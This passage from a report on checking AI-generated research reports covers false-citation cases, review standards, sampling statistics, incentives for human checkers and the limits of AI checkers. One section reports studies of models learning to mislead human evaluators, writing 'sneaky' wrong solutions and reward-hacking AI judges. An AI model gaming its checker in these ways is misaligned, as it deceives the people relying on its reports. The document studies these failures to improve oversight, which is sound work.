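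GPTZero, which found three of the cases, sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations. Fortune (2026) reports that the company says its citation checker is more than 99% accurate, and that critics often fault AI detectors for flagging human writing. GPTZero's findings about false citations deserve more trust than its estimates of AI authorship, because anyone can confirm that a cited paper is missing. The Financial Times also verified the errors in the KPMG and PwC reports. But GPTZero's rating of one PwC report as 84% likely to be entirely AI-generated depends on its own software. The company also warns that the problem will get worse, but it profits from concern about the problem.

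### Why the known cases are a biased sample

A list of scandals can't show how often reports fail, because nobody knows how many reports people checked to find them or how many they never saw. It is also a poor guide to which failures are common, because it depends on what people searched for. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* says that the company's investigations start with an automated search for invented citations, which will miss most other kinds of failure.

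A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that out of 1,000 reports, 30 contain invented references and another 300 contain none but reach badly reasoned conclusions. If outsiders expose half of the first group and 1% of the second, the public hears of 15 reports with invented references and 3 with bad reasoning. Reports with invented references then make up 83% of the exposed reports but only 9% of the faulty ones.

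Invented sources are exposed more often than weak analysis because they are easier to prove. A librarian can confirm in minutes that a cited book does not exist, and a newspaper can report this without taking sides. A claim that a report ignored the two best trials starts an argument between experts, and the firm can defend its judgment as reasonable and may be right. None of the cases in the table began with a complaint about weak analysis, although the tests of research agents suggest that it is common.

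Other factors skew the known cases in the same direction. Outsiders can check only what an organisation publishes, so a memo that misleads a minister or a board may never come to light. Famous firms attract more scrutiny than small ones. Some errors are found by luck, as when Rudge happened to know Crawford's work. Errors that reviewers catch before publication don't make the news, so we can't tell from these cases how often internal checking succeeds.

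Even easily checked errors can stay in published documents for months. Newfoundland's plan had been out for about six months before a newspaper exposed the false citations, and KPMG's report for about eight.

### Existing standards

Some professions developed checking procedures long before AI could write reports. These procedures differ widely in how many of a checker's six questions they cover. The most common new rule, disclosure of AI use, covers none of the six directly.

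| Procedure | Covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence standards | Support, quality of sources, reasoning, confidence | Readers often can't see the sources |
| Systematic reviews | Existence, topic, support, choice of sources, confidence | Slow, and limited to questions with published studies |
| Disclosure by contractors | None directly | The client still has to do the checking |
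| Consultancies' rule to compare AI output with sources | Existence, topic, support | Staff may not follow it |

US intelligence agencies have the most relevant standards for a minister's briefing, because their analysts also write for busy people who can't check the evidence. The Director of National Intelligence set out these standards in two directives in 2015. Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources and describe anything that affects the sources' quality. Directive 203 requires them to separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, consider alternative explanations, and explain their uncertainty. It also assigns numerical ranges to words of likelihood. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%.

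Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence, but not in the same sentence as the likelihood. Under these rules, the invented report on the blood pressure app might have said that the app probably lowers blood pressure in younger volunteers over eight weeks and, in a separate sentence, that confidence in any lasting benefit for older patients is low. It could not have just promised a fall of 6.2 points for two million patients. The directives make it possible to check an analyst's probabilities later, though they can't make them accurate.

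Systematic reviews, which try to find and assess all the studies on a question, are strongest where research agents are weak. Review authors normally publish their search plan in advance and record why they excluded studies, so a reader can see what they looked for and rejected. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, expects at least two people to decide independently which studies to include. Reviewers also grade the certainty of the evidence. A 2025 joint position statement by Cochrane and three other review organisations allows authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's quality. Authors remain responsible for the result and must report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgment.

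Governments have mostly responded by asking suppliers to disclose their use of AI. Britain's Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, gives departments sample questions for bidders, including whether they will use AI to deliver the service. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-22, to consider whether a contract should require such disclosure. Both documents leave much to the judgement of the official who writes the contract.

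Disclosure can go wrong even when a client has discussed AI with its supplier. In the Australian case, the department had assessed and approved one use of AI, and Deloitte then added two others without mentioning them. A useful disclosure would list each task that involved AI, who checked the output, and what they checked it against. For example, "AI drafted the footnotes, and two named people opened every source" is much more informative than "AI supported this work".

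Contracts can also give a client some power after a failure, but Deloitte's letters show that this protection can be weak too. Deloitte's agreement with the government required it to report a "Significant Event". When the finance department considered whether the errors qualified, Deloitte gave its own view that they had no material adverse effect. A contract could instead let the client decide, and require the supplier to hand over its records of what the AI produced.

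The consultancies would have prevented many of these errors by following their own rules. Deloitte told the Australian government that its staff learn to check all AI output against source materials. Anyone who had checked the Crawford footnotes this way would have found within minutes that the cited book did not exist. Before relying on such a rule, a client could ask for evidence that staff follow it, such as how many planted errors they caught in a test report.

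### Why a human reviewer is not enough

A rule that "a human must review the output" does not ensure that the reviewer can find the errors. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh identify four things people need to oversee an AI agent.

1. Knowledge of what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
2. Observation of the steps it took, including its assumptions and the material it retrieved.
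3. Control over what it may do.
4. Intervention early enough to prevent harm.

The Australian official who checked the links could have intervened because the report was not yet final. But judging by the letters, she had no way of knowing that ChatGPT had completed the citations, so she had no reason to check whether the cited books existed.

Passi and Singh base their argument partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. By chance, this fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically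 right but methodologically wrong". The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

A research report can be right by luck in the same way. An agent might recommend the better of two school reforms because one enthusiastic article happened to favour it. Someone who checked only the recommendation would approve it, and might then trust the same method on the next question, where the article the agent relies on is wrong.

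Reading the full log of an agent's work is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log had 7,230 words, more than many of the reports it might be used to check. Asking the agent to explain its work afterwards is no substitute, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

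The laboratory solved this by looking for a few signs that the work was still correct. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the lead researcher plotted both and checked that the lines rose and fell in turn. If they didn't, an earlier step in the analysis had gone wrong. A reviewer of a policy report could similarly check whether the total population matches the census or whether the reference list includes the two trials that every specialist knows. These checks are quick, but choosing them takes knowledge of the subject.

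The fieldwork covers one laboratory and a handful of coding tasks, so it can't show how often agents get the right answer by a wrong method. Whatever that rate is, Passi and Singh advise organisations to give reviewers time, training, relevant expertise and the authority to stop the work, and to secure access to the system's records in case something goes wrong. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what they call a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure she had little chance of preventing.

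The person who acts on the report also needs to know how it was checked. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, studied how intelligence analysts should tell senior decision-makers that AI contributed to an assessment. It recommended training for the decision-makers, formal accreditation for the AI systems, and presenting technical information in layers, so that busy readers get the essentials and can ask for more. On an AI research report, the top layer could read, "An AI system drafted this report. Staff compared the 12 claims behind the recommendation with their sources, and nobody has checked the other 138."

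## How much checking is enough, and why people skip it

Someone with a day to check a report of 150 claims should check every claim that the conclusion depends on, then a random sample of the others. The sample gives a rough upper limit on how many of the unchecked claims are wrong. People are harder to persuade to check carefully once the AI is usually right, because most checks then find no errors.

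### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share r of the claims is wrong and a checker picks n of them at random. The chance that all n are right is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still give her a clean sample 5% of the time solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

A checker who finds no errors in 30 claims can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%. To lower that limit to 2%, she needs to check 150 claims and find no errors. At ten minutes per claim, checking 30 claims takes five hours and checking 150 takes 25.

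The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of a large collection, such as all the reports a ministry receives in a year. For a single report, an exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit on the number of errors. If she checks 30 of its 150 claims and finds no errors, as many as 12 of the other 120 could still be wrong. To be equally confident that at most three are wrong, she would have to check 79 claims, more than half the report, and find no errors.

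Checking a random sample of citations is much better at exposing a bad report than at clearing a good one. In a test by Onweller and colleagues, 23% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations didn't support their claims. At that rate, a random sample of ten citations will include at least one failure 93% of the time. Checking ten takes less than two hours, and the result may be enough reason to send the report back.

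The limit holds only if the checker picks claims at random and recognises any errors in them. If she picks claims with free, short sources, she learns only about those claims. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 guide for medical reviewers, recommends the same formula for drug trials that recorded no harm, but tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If a checker recognises a share d of the errors she sees, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). At d = 60%, close to the accuracy of the *DeepFact* specialists, finding no errors in 30 claims rules out only error rates above 17%.

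### Claims that carry the conclusion

Checking a random sample of claims puts a bound on the report's average error rate, but a recommendation depends on particular claims. Suppose it rests on ten of the 150, and one of those ten is wrong. A random sample of 30 will miss that claim 80% of the time. Even if each of the ten is 95% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Checking all ten takes less than two hours.

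To find these claims, a checker can ask whether the recommendation would change if a given claim were false. In the invented report on the blood pressure app, the recommendation depends on the 6.2-point fall but not on the app's popularity with its users. It also depends on an unstated assumption that older patients would benefit as much as young volunteers. The checker has to add such assumptions to the list herself.

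Huang and colleagues made a similar choice for *DeepFact*. Their reports could contain hundreds of claims, so they had specialists check about 40 per report, favouring important claims and ones that seemed likely to be wrong. The collection has 944 claims from 20 reports and took more than 400 hours, including several rounds of rechecking. That is at least 20 hours per report, or $600 at the specialists' pay of roughly $30 an hour. Leaving aside the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the main test set were unsupported. That rate is a poor guide to the rest of those reports, because the researchers had looked for risky claims. A checker should likewise keep her two groups apart and apply the 3/n limit only to the random one.

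Beyond the essential claims, another check is worth its cost when

r × d × L > k,

where r is the chance that the claim is wrong, d the chance that the checker would notice, L the loss if the error gets through, and k the cost of checking. If a check costs $10, 5% of claims are wrong and the checker notices 80% of errors, it pays to check any claim whose failure would cost more than $250. If the AI improves until only 0.5% of claims are wrong, the figure rises to $2,500. An organisation is therefore right to check fewer minor claims as AI gets better. But the employee who does the checking seldom bears the loss, so she may stop much sooner than the organisation would like.

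### Why careful checking gets dearer as AI improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system's errors become rarer, a checker gains less by looking for them, and her employer must pay more to keep her looking. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, a rational firm may respond by delaying a better system, using it unchecked and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

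Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins) describes an earlier experiment in which recruiters with the better of two AI systems spent less time on each résumé.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work out how fast the cost grows. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The checker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e), and she catches an error with probability q(e). Her employer can't see her effort, so it pays her according to whether the final results are right. A result is right with probability

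1 − p(1 − q(e)).

A checker's effort affects her pay only when the AI has made an error. The first theorem covers pay that rises in proportion to the number of correct results. To keep effort above a given level, the employer must then pay at least C/p per task, where p is the AI's error rate and C depends on the level of effort. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the minimum pay. Random spot checks of her work don't lower this minimum, because her average pay still rises in proportion to her accuracy.

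To see this in numbers, let the chance of catching an error equal the effort, let the effort cost e²/2, and let the employer pay a reward R for each correct result. The checker then maximises

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2,

and her best choice is e = pR. Suppose the employer wants her to catch half of the AI's errors, so that e = 0.5.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct result | Average pay per claim | Errors caught per 1,000 claims |
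|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 100 |
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 |

The checker's effort costs her the same small amount in every row, 0.125 per claim. Almost all of her pay is for results that the AI got right without her.

The second theorem covers every pay rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for reaching a target and rewards for agreeing with colleagues. The cost still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the theorem guarantees only much slower growth, in line with log(1/p) for a checker who cares only about her average pay. As the error rate p falls from 20% to 1%, 1/p grows twentyfold while log(1/p) roughly triples.

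The proof of this result requires one fixed pay rule to work at every error rate, but an employer who knows the current rate can design a rule for it. Suppose p = 1% and the employer pays a single bonus of 82 if 100 results are all correct, and nothing otherwise. In the same example, the checker again chooses e = 0.5, but her average pay is about 0.50 per claim instead of 50. She would lose the bonus about 39% of the time despite her effort, so real employees might not accept the deal.

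Paying people for accuracy has a more basic problem when the work is a research report. The employer has to find out which claims are right, which usually means checking them again.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a way around this. The employer replaces a small share, ρ, of the AI's outputs with wrong ones whose correct versions it knows. It pays a bonus b whenever the checker corrects a planted error, or "sentinel". The checker can't tell in advance which outputs the employer has changed, so she has a reason to look carefully at all of them.

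In the example above, her best choice of effort becomes e = ρb, which no longer depends on the AI's error rate. With planted errors in 10% of tasks, a bonus of 5 keeps her effort at 0.5 whether the AI gets one claim in five wrong or one in a thousand. On average the employer pays 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.25 per claim, plus her basic wage and the cost of preparing the errors.

Planted errors also show what share of errors a checker catches, which a clean sample can't do. If a checker catches 60% of the planted errors and finds six real ones, the best guess is that there were 6/0.6 = 10 real errors and that four remain. The 60% can also serve as d in the formula for a clean sample. Both uses assume the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

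Employers can plant errors by altering a correct output, which is quick but may leave traces, or by reusing mistakes that the AI really made and people later corrected. Yin and colleagues prefer real mistakes because they look exactly like what the checker is supposed to find. If planted errors are imperfectly disguised, the checker has less incentive to check, but still some. In the example, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if she thinks that an ordinary-looking claim has only an 8% chance of being planted. If she can recognise every planted error at a glance, she has no reason to check anything else.

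The paper tested its method on simulated checkers that followed the model's assumptions about effort. In an application to survey data, the method reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money, and in one on proteins for about 70% less. It still did better than the alternatives when the simulated checkers responded to the bonus only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as expected. That is reassuring about the mathematics, but it is little evidence of how real people would respond.

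The human specialists in *DeepFact* did poorly even though their full pay depended on hidden tests. Yin and colleagues assume that a checker who makes the maximum effort catches every error. That is not true of hard claims in a research report, because a bonus can make checkers work harder without giving them the knowledge they lack.

### How a small difference in skill can end checking

Skill also affects whether people check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. She chooses the option that is best for her, and the institution bears the consequences.

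The paper's illustrative settings show how the two can come apart. The employee is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A right result is worth 8 to her and a wrong one costs her 6, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The institution bears 30% of the cost of her effort. Suppose that doing the task herself costs her 2.5. If she spends effort s on checking, she catches an AI error with probability

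1 − 1/(1 + 2αs),

where α is her checking skill. The table compares her best choice at three levels of skill with the situation before she had AI.

| Situation | Her best choice | Right results | Her payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Does the task herself | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| AI, skill 0.1 | Hands it over unchecked | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| AI, skill 0.3 | Hands it over and catches 23% of errors | 71% | 3.25 | 6.25 |
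| AI, skill 0.9 | Hands it over and catches 55% of errors | 80% | 3.96 | 8.33 |

The employee gains from AI however skilled she is at checking, but the institution gains only if she is good at it. If she is not, she finds so little in an hour of checking that it makes sense for her to skip it.

In this version, the amount of checking rises smoothly from zero as skill increases, but it can jump instead if the first part of the work takes a lot of effort and achieves little. That seems realistic for research reports, since a checker has to find a paper and learn its terms before she can judge a single sentence. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi represent this by changing the cost of checking from s to √s. With the other numbers as before, an employee with a skill of 0.27 doesn't check at all, while one with a skill of 0.28 checks as hard as she can and catches 36% of the errors. Their own payoffs differ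 by less than 0.01, but the institution gets 4.90 from the first and 6.96 from the second. A slightly harder subject could therefore make an employee stop checking altogether, without any warning to her manager.

A better AI system can also leave the institution worse off. Suppose a faster employee needs 1 unit of effort to do the task herself and has a checking skill of 0.1. When the AI is right 65% of the time, she does the work herself and the institution gets 7.20. When the AI improves to 70%, she delegates the task without checking the result, and the institution gets only 6.20 because the AI is still less accurate than she is. Once the AI is more accurate than she is, unchecked delegation leaves the institution better off than if she did the work herself, though it still misses the further gain that checking would bring.

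The researchers also fitted the model to data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and got 15 cases entirely right instead of 17. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, so this example illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

Of the remedies they consider, training people to check is usually the cheapest way to bring an employee up to the institution's standard. Another remedy is to reward checking that the institution can observe. For a report, it could pay staff to record the passage that supports each claim, which is harder to fake than a ticked box. Paying them to open sources would encourage them to do that, but not to check the claims.

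Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that skipping checks can make sense for each person and still harm everyone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If each ministry skips its checks and then cites the others' reports, they all have less reliable evidence. Hila proposes shared rules that commit everyone to checking.

### Would planted errors work for research reports?

Planted errors suit work that comes in thousands of small, similar tasks, such as labelling images, but a ministry may receive only a few long reports a month. Planting errors in 10% of a 150-claim report means writing 15 errors, and if the checker catches nine, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. The ministry would need to test her on several reports to get a useful estimate. Someone must also remove every planted error she missed, or the ministry will have put false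 claims into its own evidence.

Planted errors are also harder to disguise in a long report. Its main figures often appear in the summary, the text and a table, so a figure changed in only one place is easy to spot. Reusing the AI's past mistakes avoids this problem for image labels, but a past mistake about rail fares doesn't fit into a report on school reform. An organisation could instead give the reviewer an old report whose errors it has already found. That would be a realistic test, but it would take several days' work on a report that nobody needs.

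The most serious limit is that only some kinds of flaw can be planted. *DeepFact* planted faulty reasoning, but only within single sentences, where the researchers could confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong. An organiser could also plant some omissions. If a draft about the blood pressure app mentions the two larger trials, she could delete them and see whether the reviewer asks for them. Shallow analysis is harder to test for because there is no correct version to compare it with. Hwang and colleagues found that experts often disagree about which of two reports is better, so an employer may have no agreed answer to pay reviewers for finding.

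This could make the bonus harmful. A reviewer who has eight hours and is paid for each altered figure she finds will spend most of that time on figures, and may think less about whether the argument holds than she would have without the bonus. Organisations that plant errors should therefore also pay someone who isn't competing for the bonus to judge the reasoning.

An employer can also make checking worthwhile without planting anything. One way is to make it easier, for example by printing the relevant passage beside each claim. In the worked example, halving the cost of effort halves the reward the employer must offer. It also helps to know where errors are likely to be. Knowledge at Wharton advises firms to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose 1% of an agent's claims are wrong, but all the errors fall within a known tenth of them. Inside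 that tenth the error rate is 10%, so the reward needed for the same effort falls from 50 to 5, and the employer pays it on only a tenth of the claims. Real errors are never confined so neatly, but Hirsch and colleagues found far more of them in sentences that merge several documents than in summaries of one, and an agent could mark the merged sentences for the checker.

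## Using AI systems to check AI reports

AI checkers can find most invented references and unsupported claims, often for about a dollar per claim. They are much worse at judging whether a report used the right sources and drew the right conclusion. Running several checkers helps less than expected because different models tend to miss the same errors.

### How an automated check works

A checker that follows a report's citations goes through roughly five steps.

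1. Split the report into claims and work out which citation belongs to each, even if it stands a few sentences away.
2. Open each cited source, and set aside the ones that won't open.
3. Have a model copy out every passage that bears on the claim. A short program can then confirm that the passages appear word for word in the source, so that the model can't invent the evidence.
4. Ask a model whether the passages support the claim fully, partly or not at all.
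5. Send doubtful cases to a person, together with the passages.

The first three sentences of the invented report on the blood pressure app would pass this check. A person needs to check the recommendation to give the app to two million patients, because there is no source to compare it with.

The first step, listing a report's claims, can fail without anyone noticing. In a test of a legal claim checker, *GANDR* (2026), people labelled the claims that the tool itself had listed, so they couldn't detect any it had dropped. A report can therefore pass the check even if it contains a false claim, because the tool left that claim off the list. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk in *DeepFact* by judging whole sentences, which fail if any part fails.

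Their checker also searches beyond the cited sources. It reads the whole report for context, finds and summarises other relevant papers, and then asks detailed questions of each one. If there still isn't enough evidence, it searches again. This lets it question a claim whose only cited source is outdated or cherry-picked. With GPT-4.1, the check cost $1.16 per claim, or about $174 for a report with 150 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cut that to about $32 but lowered accuracy from 83% to 76%.

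### How often checkers agree with people

Several recent tests compared AI verdicts with human ones. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used medical claims paired with quotations, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used cited claims in answers from AI search tools. The other tests in the table used legal answers or research reports.

| Test | AI agrees with people | People agree with each other |
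|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | 89% and 91% (two annotators) | 91% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 80% to 90% (several AI judges, one annotator) | 88% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 76% | – |
| Hwang and colleagues | 75% | – |
| *GANDR* | 46% | 89% |

AI checkers agree with people about as often as people agree with each other when the claim is simple and the passage is short. They do worse on sentences from real reports. Hirsch and colleagues report agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce. Agreement was 0.62 between their checker and people, and 0.71 between two people. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which sorts citation failures into types, reports 0.79 to 0.88 between its AI judge and the majority of three annotators.

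The low figure in *GANDR* is partly due to its use of four labels, because the tool and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked support but disagreed about what was wrong with it. A checker's warning that a claim lacks support may therefore deserve more trust than its explanation of the problem.

Some AI checkers are too lenient and others too strict. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the AI judge was more lenient than the researchers in 85% of the cases where they disagreed. In the test of AI search tools, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that an annotator accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be too lenient. An organisation should find out whether its own checker is too lenient or too strict before relying on it.

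Hard claims may have no agreed answer to compare with. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two people and two AI judges rated biomedical outputs, many chosen for difficulty. At least three of the four agreed about the evidence in only 45% of cases.

*DeepFact* tested its checker against labels that experts had corrected over several rounds. The checker was right on 83% of claims with GPT-4.1 and 87% with GPT-5. The published figures imply that the GPT-5 version caught roughly four in five unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about one in twelve supported ones. Older fact-checkers that compare claims with short search snippets scored 53% to 59%, about what a program would score by accepting every claim. The test may overstate the *DeepFact* checker's accuracy, because the experts corrected their labels partly by reading its verdicts.

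### Finding invented references

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well AI systems recognise false references. Some of its 2,526 entries are real, and others have faults such as an invented title or the wrong authors. The last column of the table below assumes that 2% of references are false.

| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | Flags that are correct |
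|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| Fixed rules, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Most flags are wrong because real references far outnumber false ones. In a report with 100 references, two of them false, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would probably flag both false ones and about 16 real ones. Looking up those 18 is still much quicker than looking up all 100. For a conference with thousands of papers, the same false-alarm rate would be a serious burden.

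GPT-5.1 caught more false references when it could search databases, but it tended to flag a paper as soon as one database lacked it, and no database is complete. The two-stage system in the last row avoids this by sending the model only the entries that fixed rules can't settle. Its score is a best case, since the researchers developed the rules alongside the test.

Recent papers are also harder to check. GPT-5.1 without searches wrongly flagged 41% of the real references in the main test and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five other tools and found them useful as early warnings, but limited by gaps in databases and inconsistent results.

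### Why a second checker adds so little

Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two AI checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 5.5%, so the second checker catches less than half of the errors that the first one missed.

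Correlations of about this size are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on one test set, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula turns n judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

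n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

These three models together are worth 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open models, each used with two prompt styles, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of only 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges, but they were much less accurate than the three models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one text supports another, a task closer to citation checking. Together, the models were about as informative as two independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, and when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People disagree about many of the items, so some of these errors are debatable.

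Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

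AI models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. In the newer test by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same one. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models and found that those whose writing had less structure in common shared fewer errors. Comparing writing structure might help in choosing a second checker, though the study shows only an association.

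A human expert may be a better second checker. The percentages *DeepFact* published for its first round of AI-assisted checking correspond to 143 test claims. The experts had been wrong on 56 of these, the AI on 39, and both on 16. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 15, so the correlation between their mistakes was close to zero.

The experts gave their own verdicts first and then saw the AI's verdict and evidence. They corrected 32 mistakes and abandoned only four right answers. After two more rounds with stronger checkers, their accuracy had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from rechecking the same claims, and most of the test claims contained planted errors. Still, it seems sensible to ask experts to commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

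### Training a writer to satisfy a checker

A checker becomes less reliable once a writer learns what it accepts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with rewards meant to imitate human approval. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to judge each answer. After training, people approved more of the answers, although the model was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on this task and 18.3 on a programming task.

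That evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the training setup (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). They corrected and reran only one of the experiments, and found no support for the original claims.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check. They sometimes had the strong model play a "sneaky" role and write convincing wrong solutions, so that the weaker model could learn to catch them. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions. However, the strong model was less accurate than one trained only to give correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

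*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid that loss of accuracy by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. Accuracy did not fall, but nobody has yet tested whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check. Both methods rely on problems with known answers, and the questions in a policy report rarely have them.

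*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied longer medical and scientific answers. An AI checker rewarded a model for meeting listed criteria, and three stronger models reviewed the results. With a weak checker, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

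The checkers often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, or passages on the right topic that didn't make the required point. A research agent trained with such checkers could learn to cite pages that are relevant but don't support its claims. Even when the strong checker was used in training, judges working without the criteria preferred the untrained model. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

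Other systems exploit a checker's bias towards certain wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one whose score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because it had learned to use phrases that the AI judge scored highly. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), AI judges chose model-written sections of academic papers over expert human ones in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, and in every comparison when they used a standard list of criteria. Criteria tuned on expert writing reversed the result.

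An organisation can create a mild version of this problem without training anything. Suppose a checker catches 80% of false claims, and the agent rewrites each flagged claim until it passes. If half of the rewrites are still false, the share of the original false claims that end up false but approved is

0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.

Deleting the flagged claims would have left only 20%. Deleting them or giving them to a person is safer than letting the agent keep trying.

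### What to leave to people

AI checkers do well on some of the six questions from the start of this report and badly on others.

| Question | How well AI checkers answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Well, if a person looks up the flagged references |
| Is it on the topic? | Probably well, since the title and opening usually settle it |
| Does it support the claim? | Fairly well for simple facts, less well for complex sentences |
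| Are the sources good and representative? | Partly, since a wider search can still miss key studies |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Unreliably |
| Does the stated confidence fit the evidence? | Unreliably without a record of past accuracy |

Wu and colleagues found that an AI judge can be good at choosing between whole reports, but such a judge may still be unable to tell whether a particular conclusion is sound.

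Peer reviewers would divide citation checking between themselves and AI according to each citation's importance. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203, mostly in computing. Some interviewees would leave background citations to AI and check the crucial ones themselves. Survey respondents wanted AI to have less autonomy with citations about methods, theory and criticism than with background citations. About 88% said they lacked time to check citations, and 63% had trouble finding the exact passage cited. They most often asked for help finding it.

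These preferences don't show that the division works, and only about 3% of the researchers invited gave usable answers. Background citations can also do harm. Fang and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980 reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Many later papers cited it as evidence that opioids are not addictive, and fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that it covered only hospital patients. A lenient checker could pass such a claim because the letter contains nearly the same words, so people should still check a random sample of the background citations.

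## Training models to say how sure they are

Developers can train a model to state its confidence fairly accurately on short questions similar to those in its training. Its stated confidence is much less accurate on unfamiliar questions, and in long texts it is only a weak guide to which claims are false. None of the methods below produces a tested probability that a report's overall conclusion is correct, which is what a minister or a hospital manager would most want.

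### Why models guess

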